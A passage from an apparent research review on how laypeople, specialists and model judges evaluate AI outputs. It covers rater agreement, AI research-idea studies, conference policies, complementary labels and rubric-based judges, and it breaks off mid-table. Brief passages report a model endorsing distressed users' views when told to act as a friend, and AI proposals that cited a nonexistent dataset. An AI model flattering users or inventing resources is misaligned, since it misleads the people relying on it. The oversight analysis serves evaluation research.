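Unlike the outsiders in the grant competition, non-experts seem to be noisier than experts when they judge AI answers. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), 94 laypeople and two clinically trained raters judged GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted online about their distress. They rated how much each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of events. The table shows how well raters agreed, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement.

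| | Two laypeople | Two trained raters | Average of laypeople and average of trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Offering another view | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing the person's view | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

One likely reason for the difference is that laypeople recruited online have no common training, while the outsiders in the grant competition were all medical researchers. The task may matter too, because the trained raters identified specific features of a reply, whereas grant reviewers weigh a project's strengths and weaknesses, on which experts can reasonably differ. Averaging about three lay ratings per reply removed some of the noise, as the last column shows.

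But averaging can't recover what most laypeople miss. By majority vote, they noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had found. GPT-5.6 endorsed people's own views more often when instructed to reply as a friend than when instructed to reply as a therapist, yet laypeople rated both kinds of reply as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who has been treated unfairly may be right to want agreement.

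In a small medical study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patients' questions. The physicians gave GPT-5 the best ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety, while the laypeople here also rated all three models about equally well. But the two groups again rated different qualities, because the laypeople judged how clear, useful and trustworthy the answers seemed. The GPT-5 answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

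Non-experts therefore seem more likely to miss a difference in quality than to prefer the worse output. The main exception is when the worse output is confidently worded. All of these studies used fairly short outputs. Readers would probably miss more in a forty-page report that spans several fields, though these studies did not measure that. If a hospital asked non-experts to choose between two such reports, they might find both equally good and pick the one with the cheaper recommendation, even if a specialist would have rejected it.

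## Experts judging AI research ideas and reports

When an AI output is itself research, researchers from the same field can evaluate it, and they should notice much that laypeople miss. But expertise helped surprisingly little in predicting whether an idea would work. In the main study, specialists rated a model's research ideas above ideas from other researchers, and the advantage disappeared once people had carried the ideas out. Finished reports and papers raise another problem, because they can now look expert even if nobody involved understands the subject.

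### Rating ideas that nobody has tried

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one project proposal each. All the projects had to be about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a language model, because such projects need few resources. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then picked the best itself. For a third set of proposals, one of the three researchers running the study picked the best AI ideas by hand.

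Then 79 specialists wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the proposals came from. An AI model had rewritten every proposal in the same style, and in a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right only half the time. Names and prose style therefore had little chance to affect the scores, though the AI proposals were longer (1,186 words on average, compared with 902 for the human ones).

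The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Most researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

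Reviewers gave little weight to feasibility. The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. In the medical grant competition, by contrast, evaluators marked down the most novel proposals.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked how often one group's best and worst quarters of the ideas matched the other group's scores. They matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. The researchers suggest that reviewers agree less on ideas because there are no results to look at. Averages over 49 ideas can still reveal a difference between people's ideas and models' ideas, but a single idea's score is weak evidence of its quality.

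### Rating the same ideas after carrying them out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 other researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea within them. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper about the results. Then 58 specialists, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and the code.

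| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

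The fall is probably smaller than the table suggests. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, above the averages of 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas that people carried out had averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 for their full set. If these differences were mostly luck, the scores would have moved back towards the full-set averages anyway. Measured from those averages, the AI ideas lost about 1.1 points of effectiveness relative to the human ideas instead of 1.8, which is still a large drop.

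Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers judged that the two groups of projects were about equally faithful to the original ideas and that their code was equally good. The people carrying out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours compared with 113), but they knew their topics slightly better.

Some of the AI proposals included work that was unlikely to be carried out. Six planned studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic tests to save time and money. One of these plans, to have native speakers rate a model's answers, was a major reason reviewers found the proposal exciting. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. People usually expect to have to run the studies they propose, so a plan for a large study is some evidence that a project is realistic when it comes from a person, but not when it comes from a model.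 However, leaving out the six proposals did not change the conclusions.

Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the method would work and said that their verdict depended on it. Once reviewers had results, they also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, and questioned whether a method would work elsewhere. A careful reader could have found some of these weaknesses in the proposals, since each included a step-by-step plan for the experiments, and a checklist might help with those. But reading a proposal could not have shown for certain that a method performed no better than a simpler one.

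The reviewers here were specialists, but they needed results that nobody had yet. Adding more specialists would reduce the noise in the scores but would not supply those results. The problem in the medical grant competition was different, because outsiders there probably missed flaws that specialists could see.

The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. The samples are too small to show that reviewing proposals is useless, since the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.3 for the AI ideas and almost 0.6 for the human ones. In the much larger study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts' scores predicted what funded projects later published. Scores for proposals probably contain some information, but not enough to trust one reviewer's view of one idea.

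### Studies with newer models

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repetition with newer models, *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know the source rated a sample of AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, so the AI proposals again looked better than they were likely to perform.

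This study does not cleanly repeat the 2024 one, because its human entries are published papers, which leaves out most human ideas that failed. The human ideas in the 2024 study were mostly devised within ten days. Experts could have preferred the human entries this time because those entries were stronger, even if the models had also improved. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

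The AI proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. They may be right, but reviewers who undervalue unfamiliar ideas would produce the same pattern. Someone would have to carry out a sample of these proposals to find out which explanation is correct.

In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) also found that ideas were the weaker part of AI research. AI papers trailed human papers by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and by 0.90 in execution.

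AI models can now carry out some ideas themselves, which makes testing much cheaper. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 tried to carry out ideas from several models for two tasks in training language models, and got between 42% and 78% of them to run. But on one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Claude carried them out, and only 42% when GPT-5 did. An idea may therefore fail because of who carried it out, whether that was a model or a human researcher.

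The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, one of the weaker models, beat the standard method on both tasks. This is little evidence of how good its typical idea was, but the typical idea hardly matters when a computer can measure success, because a developer can try all 50 and keep the best without asking a reviewer. A hospital can't do this with 50 plans for monitoring its wastewater, since each would take years to test.

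### Long surveys outside the evaluators' fields

A survey article summarises and organises the research on a topic. It makes no predictions, so a specialist could in principle check all of it. In *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) evaluated DAS, an AI system that writes such articles. Three outside researchers with backgrounds in language models and related areas of AI ranked complete surveys without knowing which system had written them. Of the 30 topics, 21 were in computer science and nine were in other fields, such as the discovery of battery materials.

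The evaluators preferred DAS to a simpler system on 27 of the 30 topics, and to an older system, AutoSurvey, on 19 of the 21 topics AutoSurvey could handle. Xu and colleagues call the evaluators domain experts, but say they did not recruit a specialist for each topic or ask anyone to verify every technical claim. Each evaluator also had about 4,200 pages to read, which left little time for checking sources.

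All three evaluators preferred DAS on every one of the nine topics outside computer science. They also agreed in comparing DAS with the simpler system on 20 of the 21 computer science topics, which they knew better. Unfamiliar subjects therefore did not make them hesitate. This is a little worrying, because evaluators trying to judge the chemistry in a survey of battery materials, and aware that they couldn't, should have disagreed or declared more ties. They were probably responding to qualities that people can see without knowing the subject.

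DAS's surveys averaged 47 pages, and a model judge gave them full marks for figures and tables. The simpler system's surveys averaged 14 pages and scored 1.37 out of 5 for figures and tables. This was only one of the judge's 16 criteria, but it accounts for nearly three quarters of DAS's lead over the simpler system (0.23 of 0.31 points). Length can't fully explain the evaluators' choices, because AutoSurvey's articles averaged 112 pages and usually lost.

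These rankings support the claim that researchers find DAS's surveys better organised and more complete, which is useful, for instance, to someone who wants a first draft and will check it. They are much weaker evidence that the surveys are accurate. The instructions asked evaluators to consider whether the literature supported the important claims, but a reader from another field can usually see only that a claim has a citation. The hospital report's false claim about ten days of warning could easily have survived unanimous approval by the same three people.

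An alternative is to match evaluators to topics. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI research ideas from 105 computer scientists, sending each pair to someone who claimed expertise in the topic. The ideas were much shorter than a survey article, so judging them is only roughly comparable to judging one.

Two of these specialists agreed on which idea was better overall in 56.8% of cases, and on which was more feasible in 53.8%. The evaluators of DAS were unanimous in 87.5% of their comparisons, but this may reflect an easier task rather than better judgment. Two research ideas based on the same literature may be about equally good, while a 47-page survey with figures is easy to tell apart from a 14-page one without them. The two studies are also much closer on measures of agreement that correct for chance, at 0.61 and 0.73.

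Chen and colleagues' ranking of the AI systems was very stable, even though individual votes were noisy. When they repeatedly dropped half the reviewers at random, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. If the better of two systems wins 60% of comparisons (an invented figure), a single vote is not much better than a coin toss, but a majority of 101 independent votes picks the better system about 98% of the time. Combining many votes helps a developer choose between systems, but it doesn't help a reader judge one idea. A stable ranking can also be wrong if most specialists overlook the same weaknesses before an idea has been tried, as the reviewers in the 2025 study seem to have done.

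### New rules for papers in theoretical computer science

Until recently, a paper that solved a hard mathematical problem was good evidence that its authors understood the problem, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. Because of AI tools, this is no longer true. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now make progress on important problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it, and might be unable to answer basic questions when they present their work. The committee therefore adopted several rules for the 2027 conference, each meant to restore something reviewers could once take for granted.

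One rule limits each author to five submissions. Writing a paper used to take months, so submitting one showed that the author thought it was worth the time. With a limit, authors who have more than five papers must again choose the ones they believe in. But the committee also worries about people who don't know the field's standards, and many of them may have only one or two papers to submit. ICLR deals with this group more directly by allowing 20 papers per author but only one for people who have never published at a major AI conference. That rule is also harder on talented newcomers.

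Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit. The previous two STOC conferences received about 800 each, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been even more without the limit.

Authors must also give their names, and the conference makes every submission public. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work and to submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts. Both rules put the authors' reputation at risk, which gives them a reason to check a proof that an AI model has written. This works best for authors with a reputation to lose. But reviewers who see the names may favour famous authors, as they did in the experiment by Huber and colleagues. In mathematics, a famous name may have less influence on whether reviewers believe a result, especially if a computer has checked the proof,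 but it could still affect how important they think the result is.

The video rule addresses authors' understanding most directly. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and explain the paper for 20 to 30 minutes. The video should cover why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps. AI tools may help with the slides, but an author must give the talk. STOC's *Call for Papers* also gives substantial weight to clear writing, but clarity is a poor test of understanding now that AI models write clearly.

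A video is harder to fake than a well-written introduction, but still not very hard, because an author could ask a model for a script and rehearse it. A short conversation would be a better test, because the author could not prepare for every question, but it would take far more organising. Dividing the videos among the committee's 99 members, with one member watching each video, would take each member only about seven hours.

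Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This is in tension with the committee's statement that the paper is still the main thing being evaluated. An author who is nervous or speaking a second language could have a correct and important result rejected. The rule makes more sense given that the conference is also meant to let researchers learn from one another, since a correct proof that nobody can explain makes a bad talk.

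Someone evaluating an AI report could similarly ask the person who submits it to explain it from beginning to end without notes. With the hospital report, either that person or a listener could then notice the mistake about the ten days of warning.

Nobody knows yet whether the STOC rules work. Authors will hear the decisions on February 1, 2027, and the talks take place in June. The committee calls the rules experiments and intends to keep the ones that work, but it introduced them all at once, so it will have trouble telling which ones made a difference. FOCS, another major conference in the field, is also considering changes. Its organisers are collecting opinions until January 4, 2027, through Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*. If the two conferences chose different rules, comparing their results would show more than either conference could alone.

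## Dividing the evaluation of one AI output among specialists

A developer that can't find one person who understands a whole AI output can divide the evaluation among specialists. One proposal is to ask specialists only to rule out wrong answers. Researchers have also built specialists' reasoning into an automatic evaluator, and had specialists write criteria for a model to apply. Each approach lets specialists stay within what they know. These approaches catch errors within one field fairly well, but they can miss a false claim that spans fields unless somebody thinks to check it.

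### Ruling out one wrong answer

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have a heart disease without knowing what disease the patient does have. Specialists need to know only their own field to rule out an answer from it, but they may need to know every field to pick the right answer. Yin and colleagues base a method of scalable oversight on this. The cardiologist's "no" is a complementary label, which identifies a wrong option, whereas an ordinary label identifies the right one.

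The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option, such as a group of diseases, belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary label.

Suppose a model answers many such questions. Let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy, and e the share of complementary labels that exclude the very option the model chose. If the model is right, its choice can't be the excluded option. If it is wrong, it chose one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the excluded option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with a probability of 1/(K − 1). Therefore

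e = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)e

If the model chose the excluded option on 10% of four-option questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. It was wrong on 30% of the questions, and the specialists happened to exclude its choice in a third of those cases. The developer learns the model's accuracy without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The disadvantage is that the formula multiplies any chance error in e by K − 1. To be as precise as one ordinary label, the developer needs

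1 + (K − 2)/A

complementary labels. For four options and 70% accuracy this is about 3.9, so 386 complementary labels are worth 100 ordinary ones. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71.

Some specialists will say yes, so a developer would normally have both kinds of label. If it asks one specialist about each of 400 four-option questions, it gets about 100 yeses and 300 noes. For a model with 70% accuracy, these labels are together worth about 178 full answers. A developer with a specialist for every option could instead ask them about the same question in turn until only one option remains, which takes 2.25 requests on average. The same 400 requests would then produce about 178 full answers and also show which questions the model got wrong. The main advantage of complementary labels therefore seems to be that the developer never has to wait for a second specialist.

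### Tests of complementary labels

Yin and colleagues tried the method on standard tests with known answers, with GPT-5-nano as the model. The table shows results for three of them, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), MedQA-USMLE (medical licensing questions) and GPQA (difficult science questions). The estimates are averages over three runs with 300 ordinary labels each (120 for GPQA), and the figures after "±" are standard deviations. The last column adds K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary one.

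| Test | Accuracy on the whole test | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA-USMLE (4 options) | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (4 options) | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |

As the formula predicts, complementary labels alone gave much less certain estimates, especially with ten options. Combining both kinds of label reduced the uncertainty but didn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth, probably because of chance in a small sample like GPQA's.

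The method did worst when a model had to sort Japanese company reports into 16 industries. The estimate of the model's accuracy from complementary labels was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, which made the estimate nearly useless. On a larger version of the dataset, with 3,269 reports, the estimate was 26.6% and the standard deviation was 5.9 points.

Yin and colleagues also used the labels to improve AI systems. Two existing programs searched for better ways to organise a model's work, using complementary labels to score each attempt. One program found a system that lists the medical principles in a text before classifying it. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. This is promising, but the study reports the better result from two scoring methods in each case, which probably inflates the results slightly.

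A bigger limitation is that no specialists took part in the experiments. A computer randomly excluded wrong options from questions with known answers. The results therefore confirm that the arithmetic works, but not that specialists can reliably rule out options in their own fields.

### Uneven exclusions and mistaken specialists

The estimate is right only if specialists exclude each wrong option equally often. Yin and colleagues warn, for example, against asking people to pick the most plausible wrong option. The table uses invented patterns to show what could happen with four options and a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

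| What the specialists exclude | How often the model chose the excluded option | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong option equally often | 10% | 70% |
| Mostly the tempting options that the model falls for | 20% | 40% |
| Only absurd options that the model never chooses | 0% | 100% |
| Each wrong option equally often, but 5% of exclusions are the right answer | 13% | 61% |

Specialists who can choose which options to exclude may well pick the absurd ones, because those are the easiest to be sure about, and the model would then look perfect. Picking the specialist at random prevents this only if every option has a specialist. If nobody can judge the infection-control option, for instance, nobody will exclude it, and a model that often chooses it by mistake will look more accurate than it is.

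Random selection doesn't help with the last row, where specialists make mistakes. Even one wrong exclusion in twenty lowers the estimate by nine points. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they cite earlier research on learning from such labels.

### Building expert reasoning into an automatic evaluator

Complementary labels use very little of what a specialist knows. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a way to use more. The company Forum AI interviewed senior experts while they evaluated the same AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their judgment. A small team turned the recurring steps into written standards with rating scales. Other experts then labelled a set of answers independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If experts kept disagreeing about a standard,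 the team revised it. Finally, engineers adjusted a model judge to reproduce the experts' labels as closely as they could.

Forum AI has tested this on answers about the news. To rate an answer's sources, for example, the judge sorts each citation into one of six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, and decides whether a state controls the outlet. The experts' formula then converts these labels into a score from 0 to 100.

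The table shows results on answers the engineers had not used to adjust the judge. Agreement between experts is 1 if perfect and 0 if no better than chance. The judge's match with the consensus is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge misses a label the experts gave or adds one they didn't.

| Task | Agreement between two experts | Judge's match with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
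| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Political neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so the judge's higher numbers don't mean that it is more reliable than an expert. Forum AI wanted agreement of at least 0.67 between experts, and the experts fell just short of that on political lean.

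Forum AI also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to develop their own standards for sources. The agents saw example answers and citations but no expert labels, and they could revise their work once. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, Claude Code scored 0.03 and Codex scored 0.30 for agreeing with the experts about which sources were bad. The calibrated judge, which also used Claude Code, scored 0.79.

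This shows that a capable model can fail to guess what experts mean by a bad source. It is weaker evidence that a developer needs the whole procedure, because nobody had told the agents that the experts counted all commercial and informal sources as bad. A fairer comparison would give an agent the finished standards without further adjustment. If it did nearly as well as the calibrated judge, the written standards would explain most of the judge's advantage. Forum AI plans to study the contribution of expert input in more detail, but an outside test would be more convincing because Forum AI built the judge.

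Even the calibrated judge was much better at rating single citations than whole answers. Its ranking of answers by source quality correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' ranking (0.14 for Claude Code and 0.16 for Codex). This may be partly because averaging over an answer's citations gives many answers similar scores, which are hard to rank.

### What agreement with partly competent experts shows

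*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* acknowledges that expert consensus is not truth, and that another panel might have set different targets for the judge. The problem is worse when each expert understands only part of the work. If they all miss the same kind of error, the judge learns to miss it too.

In an invented example, specialists evaluate 100 reports, 20 of which contain a false cross-field claim. They mistakenly approve those 20 and judge the other 80 correctly. One model judge matches the specialists' verdicts on all 100 reports. Another differs from them only in catching 15 of the false claims.

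| | Agreement with the specialists | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that copies the specialists | 100% | 80% |
| Judge that also catches 15 false claims | 85% | 95% |

A developer that chooses whichever judge best matches the specialists will choose the worse one. Training the better judge to match them more closely will remove its ability to catch these errors.

Settling disagreements can cause a similar loss. When a larger group of Forum AI's experts can't agree on a label, the majority decides. This is reasonable if they all know the subject, but in a mixed panel the majority could outvote the only person who understands the problem. The final label would then look more certain than it is, as happens with deference on grant panels. Recording such disagreements instead of always reducing them to one label would help, and Forum AI wants to do this in future.

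The same caution applies when a model agrees with experts more often than they agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. With only ten pairs of reports, the difference could be chance. Even a real difference would only show that the model is good at predicting the verdict of most experts. To test whether a judge finds errors, a developer should plant errors in the reports, so that the right verdict is known without asking the specialists.

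### Criteria written by specialists

Specialists can also write a rubric in advance and leave the scoring to a model. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to be either true or false of an answer, concern only one thing, and contain all the information needed to apply it. Independent experts who checked the finished criteria agreed with 93.9% of them.

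For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several model judges decided which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met. The table shows how well each kind of evaluator agreed with an expert.

| Evaluator | Agreement, corrected for chance | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

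Two of the models therefore agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. But the experts didn't agree very well with each other. If answers met about half of the criteria, a figure of 0.589 would mean two experts gave different verdicts on about one criterion in five, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective. It seems easier to agree that a criterion is sensible than to agree on whether an answer meets it.

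Results in medicine look similar. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts gave the same rating as a model judge 80.1% of the time on average, across 6,075 comparisons. The comparisons came from only 12 hand-picked cases, so the figure might differ for a typical patient.

Even when evaluators agree on each criterion in a rubric, the rubric may not measure overall quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by telling it to be more or less thorough, precise and willing to take a position, among other things. When lawyers compared two answers directly, they preferred the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. When they used rubrics written by other legal experts, that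 answer got the higher score 54.2% of the time (with ties counted as half), and each evaluation took more than twice as long.

One reason is that answers from different quality levels received the same number of rubric points in about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance.

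But the better answers also tended to be longer, and the researchers estimate that about two thirds of direct comparison's advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, lawyers would have preferred the better answer only about 56% of the time, barely above the rate for rubrics. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a more thorough legal analysis usually has to be longer.

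A hospital with a single report can't compare it directly with another. Comparison would also be a poor way to find a particular error, since both reports might contain it. A rubric at least shows which points the evaluators checked.

### Models as stand-ins for specialists

If a model agrees with specialists about as well as they agree with one another, a developer might let it replace some of them, but a model can be a good substitute in one field and a poor one in another. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote tasks that call for reports of several pages, along with criteria for scoring the reports. When GPT-5 applied these criteria, its agreement with the specialists, measured by F1 score, was 0.90 in physics but only 0.68 in chemistry and 0.69 in finance. Newer models are probably better overall, but a hospital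 still shouldn't assume that a model able to replace its statistician can also replace its genomicist.

Specialists agreed with one another much more in this study than in PRBench, scoring 0.91 on a similar scale corrected for chance. A model may therefore agree with experts as well as they agree with one another on one set of tasks, but fall far short of that on another.

Models may also lack a field's unwritten standards. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals, and in 54 comments they noted that a review had missed the field's norms. These norms include what counts as enough evidence, which a reader outside the field is unlikely to know either.

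Using several models instead of several specialists helps less than it seems to, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of three language models and found it less accurate than the best single judge on every set of tasks. The study also looked at 83 cases in which another kind of model was confidently wrong, and the median repeated the wrong answer in all of them. Rewriting the rubric may not solve this, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

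Several models can still be useful if the developer combines the problems they find rather than their verdicts, as with grant reviewers' criticisms. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that AI reviewers together detected 83.3% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, while the best single model detected 71.6%. A combined list keeps problems that only one model notices, which a median would discard. The list will probably also contain more false alarms, so someone has to check it.

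### Which errors each method would catch

The hospital report could contain several kinds of error. Suppose that the genomicist, the statistician and the health economist apply each method to it.

| Error in the hospital report | Ruling out wrong options | Judge trained on the specialists' labels | Specialists' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable sequencing method | Yes, if the genomicist gets the question | Yes, if the standards cover it | Yes, if a criterion covers it |
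| Unreliable sources | No, unless a question asks about them | Yes | Yes, if a criterion covers them |
| Unrealistic 75% cut in transmission | No, without an infection-control specialist | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Ten days of warning that ignore the wait for results | No | No, because the specialists approved the claim | Only if someone thought of the delay |

Another problem with complementary labels here is that they measure how often a model is right over many questions, and the hospital has only one report. But Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can become multiple-choice questions. When software fails, for instance, each engineer can say whether the fault is in their own component.

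The hospital could similarly ask which section contains the mistake. Each of the three specialists would correctly rule out their own section. The method works only if one of the options is correct, but here the mistake is a mismatch between two sections. The hospital could add "the sections don't fit together" as an option, but it would then need someone who can judge it.

The calibrated judge would do well on the report's sources. It could confirm that the ten-day figure comes from a good journal and the sequencing times from a good laboratory, but the report's conclusion could still be false. Forum AI has not yet validated its judge of factual accuracy, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one separately. Such a judge might approve "the signal appears ten days early" and "results take one to two weeks" without detecting that together they contradict the promised savings.

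A rubric has the best chance of catching the mistake. It could include the criterion "subtracts the wait for results from the warning time", which follows the rule that each criterion should concern only one thing. But the genomicist would write criteria about sequencing and the economist about costs, and each might reasonably assume that the other will deal with the delay.

### Giving one evaluator the joins between fields

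The obvious remedy is to make one evaluator responsible for the places where one section uses a figure or conclusion from another. This evaluator would list them and ask the specialists on both sides what each figure or conclusion means. In the hospital report, the economist takes the ten-day figure from the statistician. The statistician would say that the ten days start when staff collect the sample, and the economist would say that the hospital can only act once it has a result. The evaluator doesn't need to be an expert in either field to see that the two are counting from different points.

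The list would also show figures that nobody has checked, such as the 75% cut in transmission. The evaluator couldn't say whether 75% is realistic, but could tell the hospital to ask someone in infection control.

No published study seems to have tested this role. The readers in the British pilot had a broader task than checking joins, and their effect is unknown. The synthesis criteria in ResearchRubrics are probably the closest existing check on AI reports. Sharma and colleagues found that missing synthesis and unmet implicit requirements together made up 45% to 50% of the failures of three AI research tools, so synthesis is a sensible place to look for errors.

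In that study, model judges matched people's verdicts with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76. These scores combine all the criteria, so they don't separately measure how well a model judges synthesis. Adding a short example to each criterion raised agreement slightly, but having a model expand the wording lowered it by about 20 points. So a hospital writing a criterion for joins should keep it short and add an example, such as a lead time that starts on different days in two sections.

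A model could also prepare the list of joins. Comparing every number in a forty-page report is tedious for a person, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* suggests that AI reviewers are better suited to exhaustive technical checks, while people concentrate on higher-level judgments. It would be safer if a different model from the one that wrote the report made the list and the specialists confirmed what each figure means.

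To test the role, a developer could plant mismatches between sections in some AI reports and leave others unchanged. Half of the evaluation teams would get an evaluator who checks only whether the sections fit together, and the other half would get an additional specialist from a field already on the team. All the teams would be the same size, so any difference in the errors they find would not just come from extra labour. The developer should also count false alarms, because someone whose only task is to find mismatches may report some that don't exist.

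This evaluator would probably be most useful for finding mismatched dates, units, populations and definitions. Some cross-field claims need expertise in both fields. For example, judging whether a statistical model suits the errors that sequencing produces requires someone trained in both genomics and statistics, or a genomicist and a statistician working together. An evaluator who knows neither field could raise the question but not answer it.

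## Where reviewing research and evaluating AI outputs differ

Reviewers of research and evaluators of AI outputs can make the same mistake for the same reason, such as not knowing another specialist's field. The most important difference is that developers use evaluators' scores to choose AI outputs and to train the models that write them, so gaps in evaluators' knowledge do more harm. AI outputs also have no author with a reputation to lose, and there are far more of them. Evaluators can partly offset these problems because they can often check outputs immediately and question the model as much as they like. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes determine whether an output is correct, but not whether it is important.

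### Choosing outputs by the evaluator's own scores

A developer can have a model write 16 answers to the same request and keep the one with the highest score. In an invented example, an answer's quality is U + V, where U is the part the evaluator can judge and V is the rest. The evaluator substitutes a proxy P, such as fluent style, for V and scores the answer as U + P.

Assume that U, V and P each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that U is independent of V and P, and that the 16 answers are independent of one another. The highest of 16 draws from such a distribution is 1.766 on average. If ρ is the correlation between P and V, keeping the answer with the best score raises quality by an average of

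gain = 1.766 × (1 + ρ)/√2

| How the developer picks the best of 16 | Gain in U | Gain in V | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true quality | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
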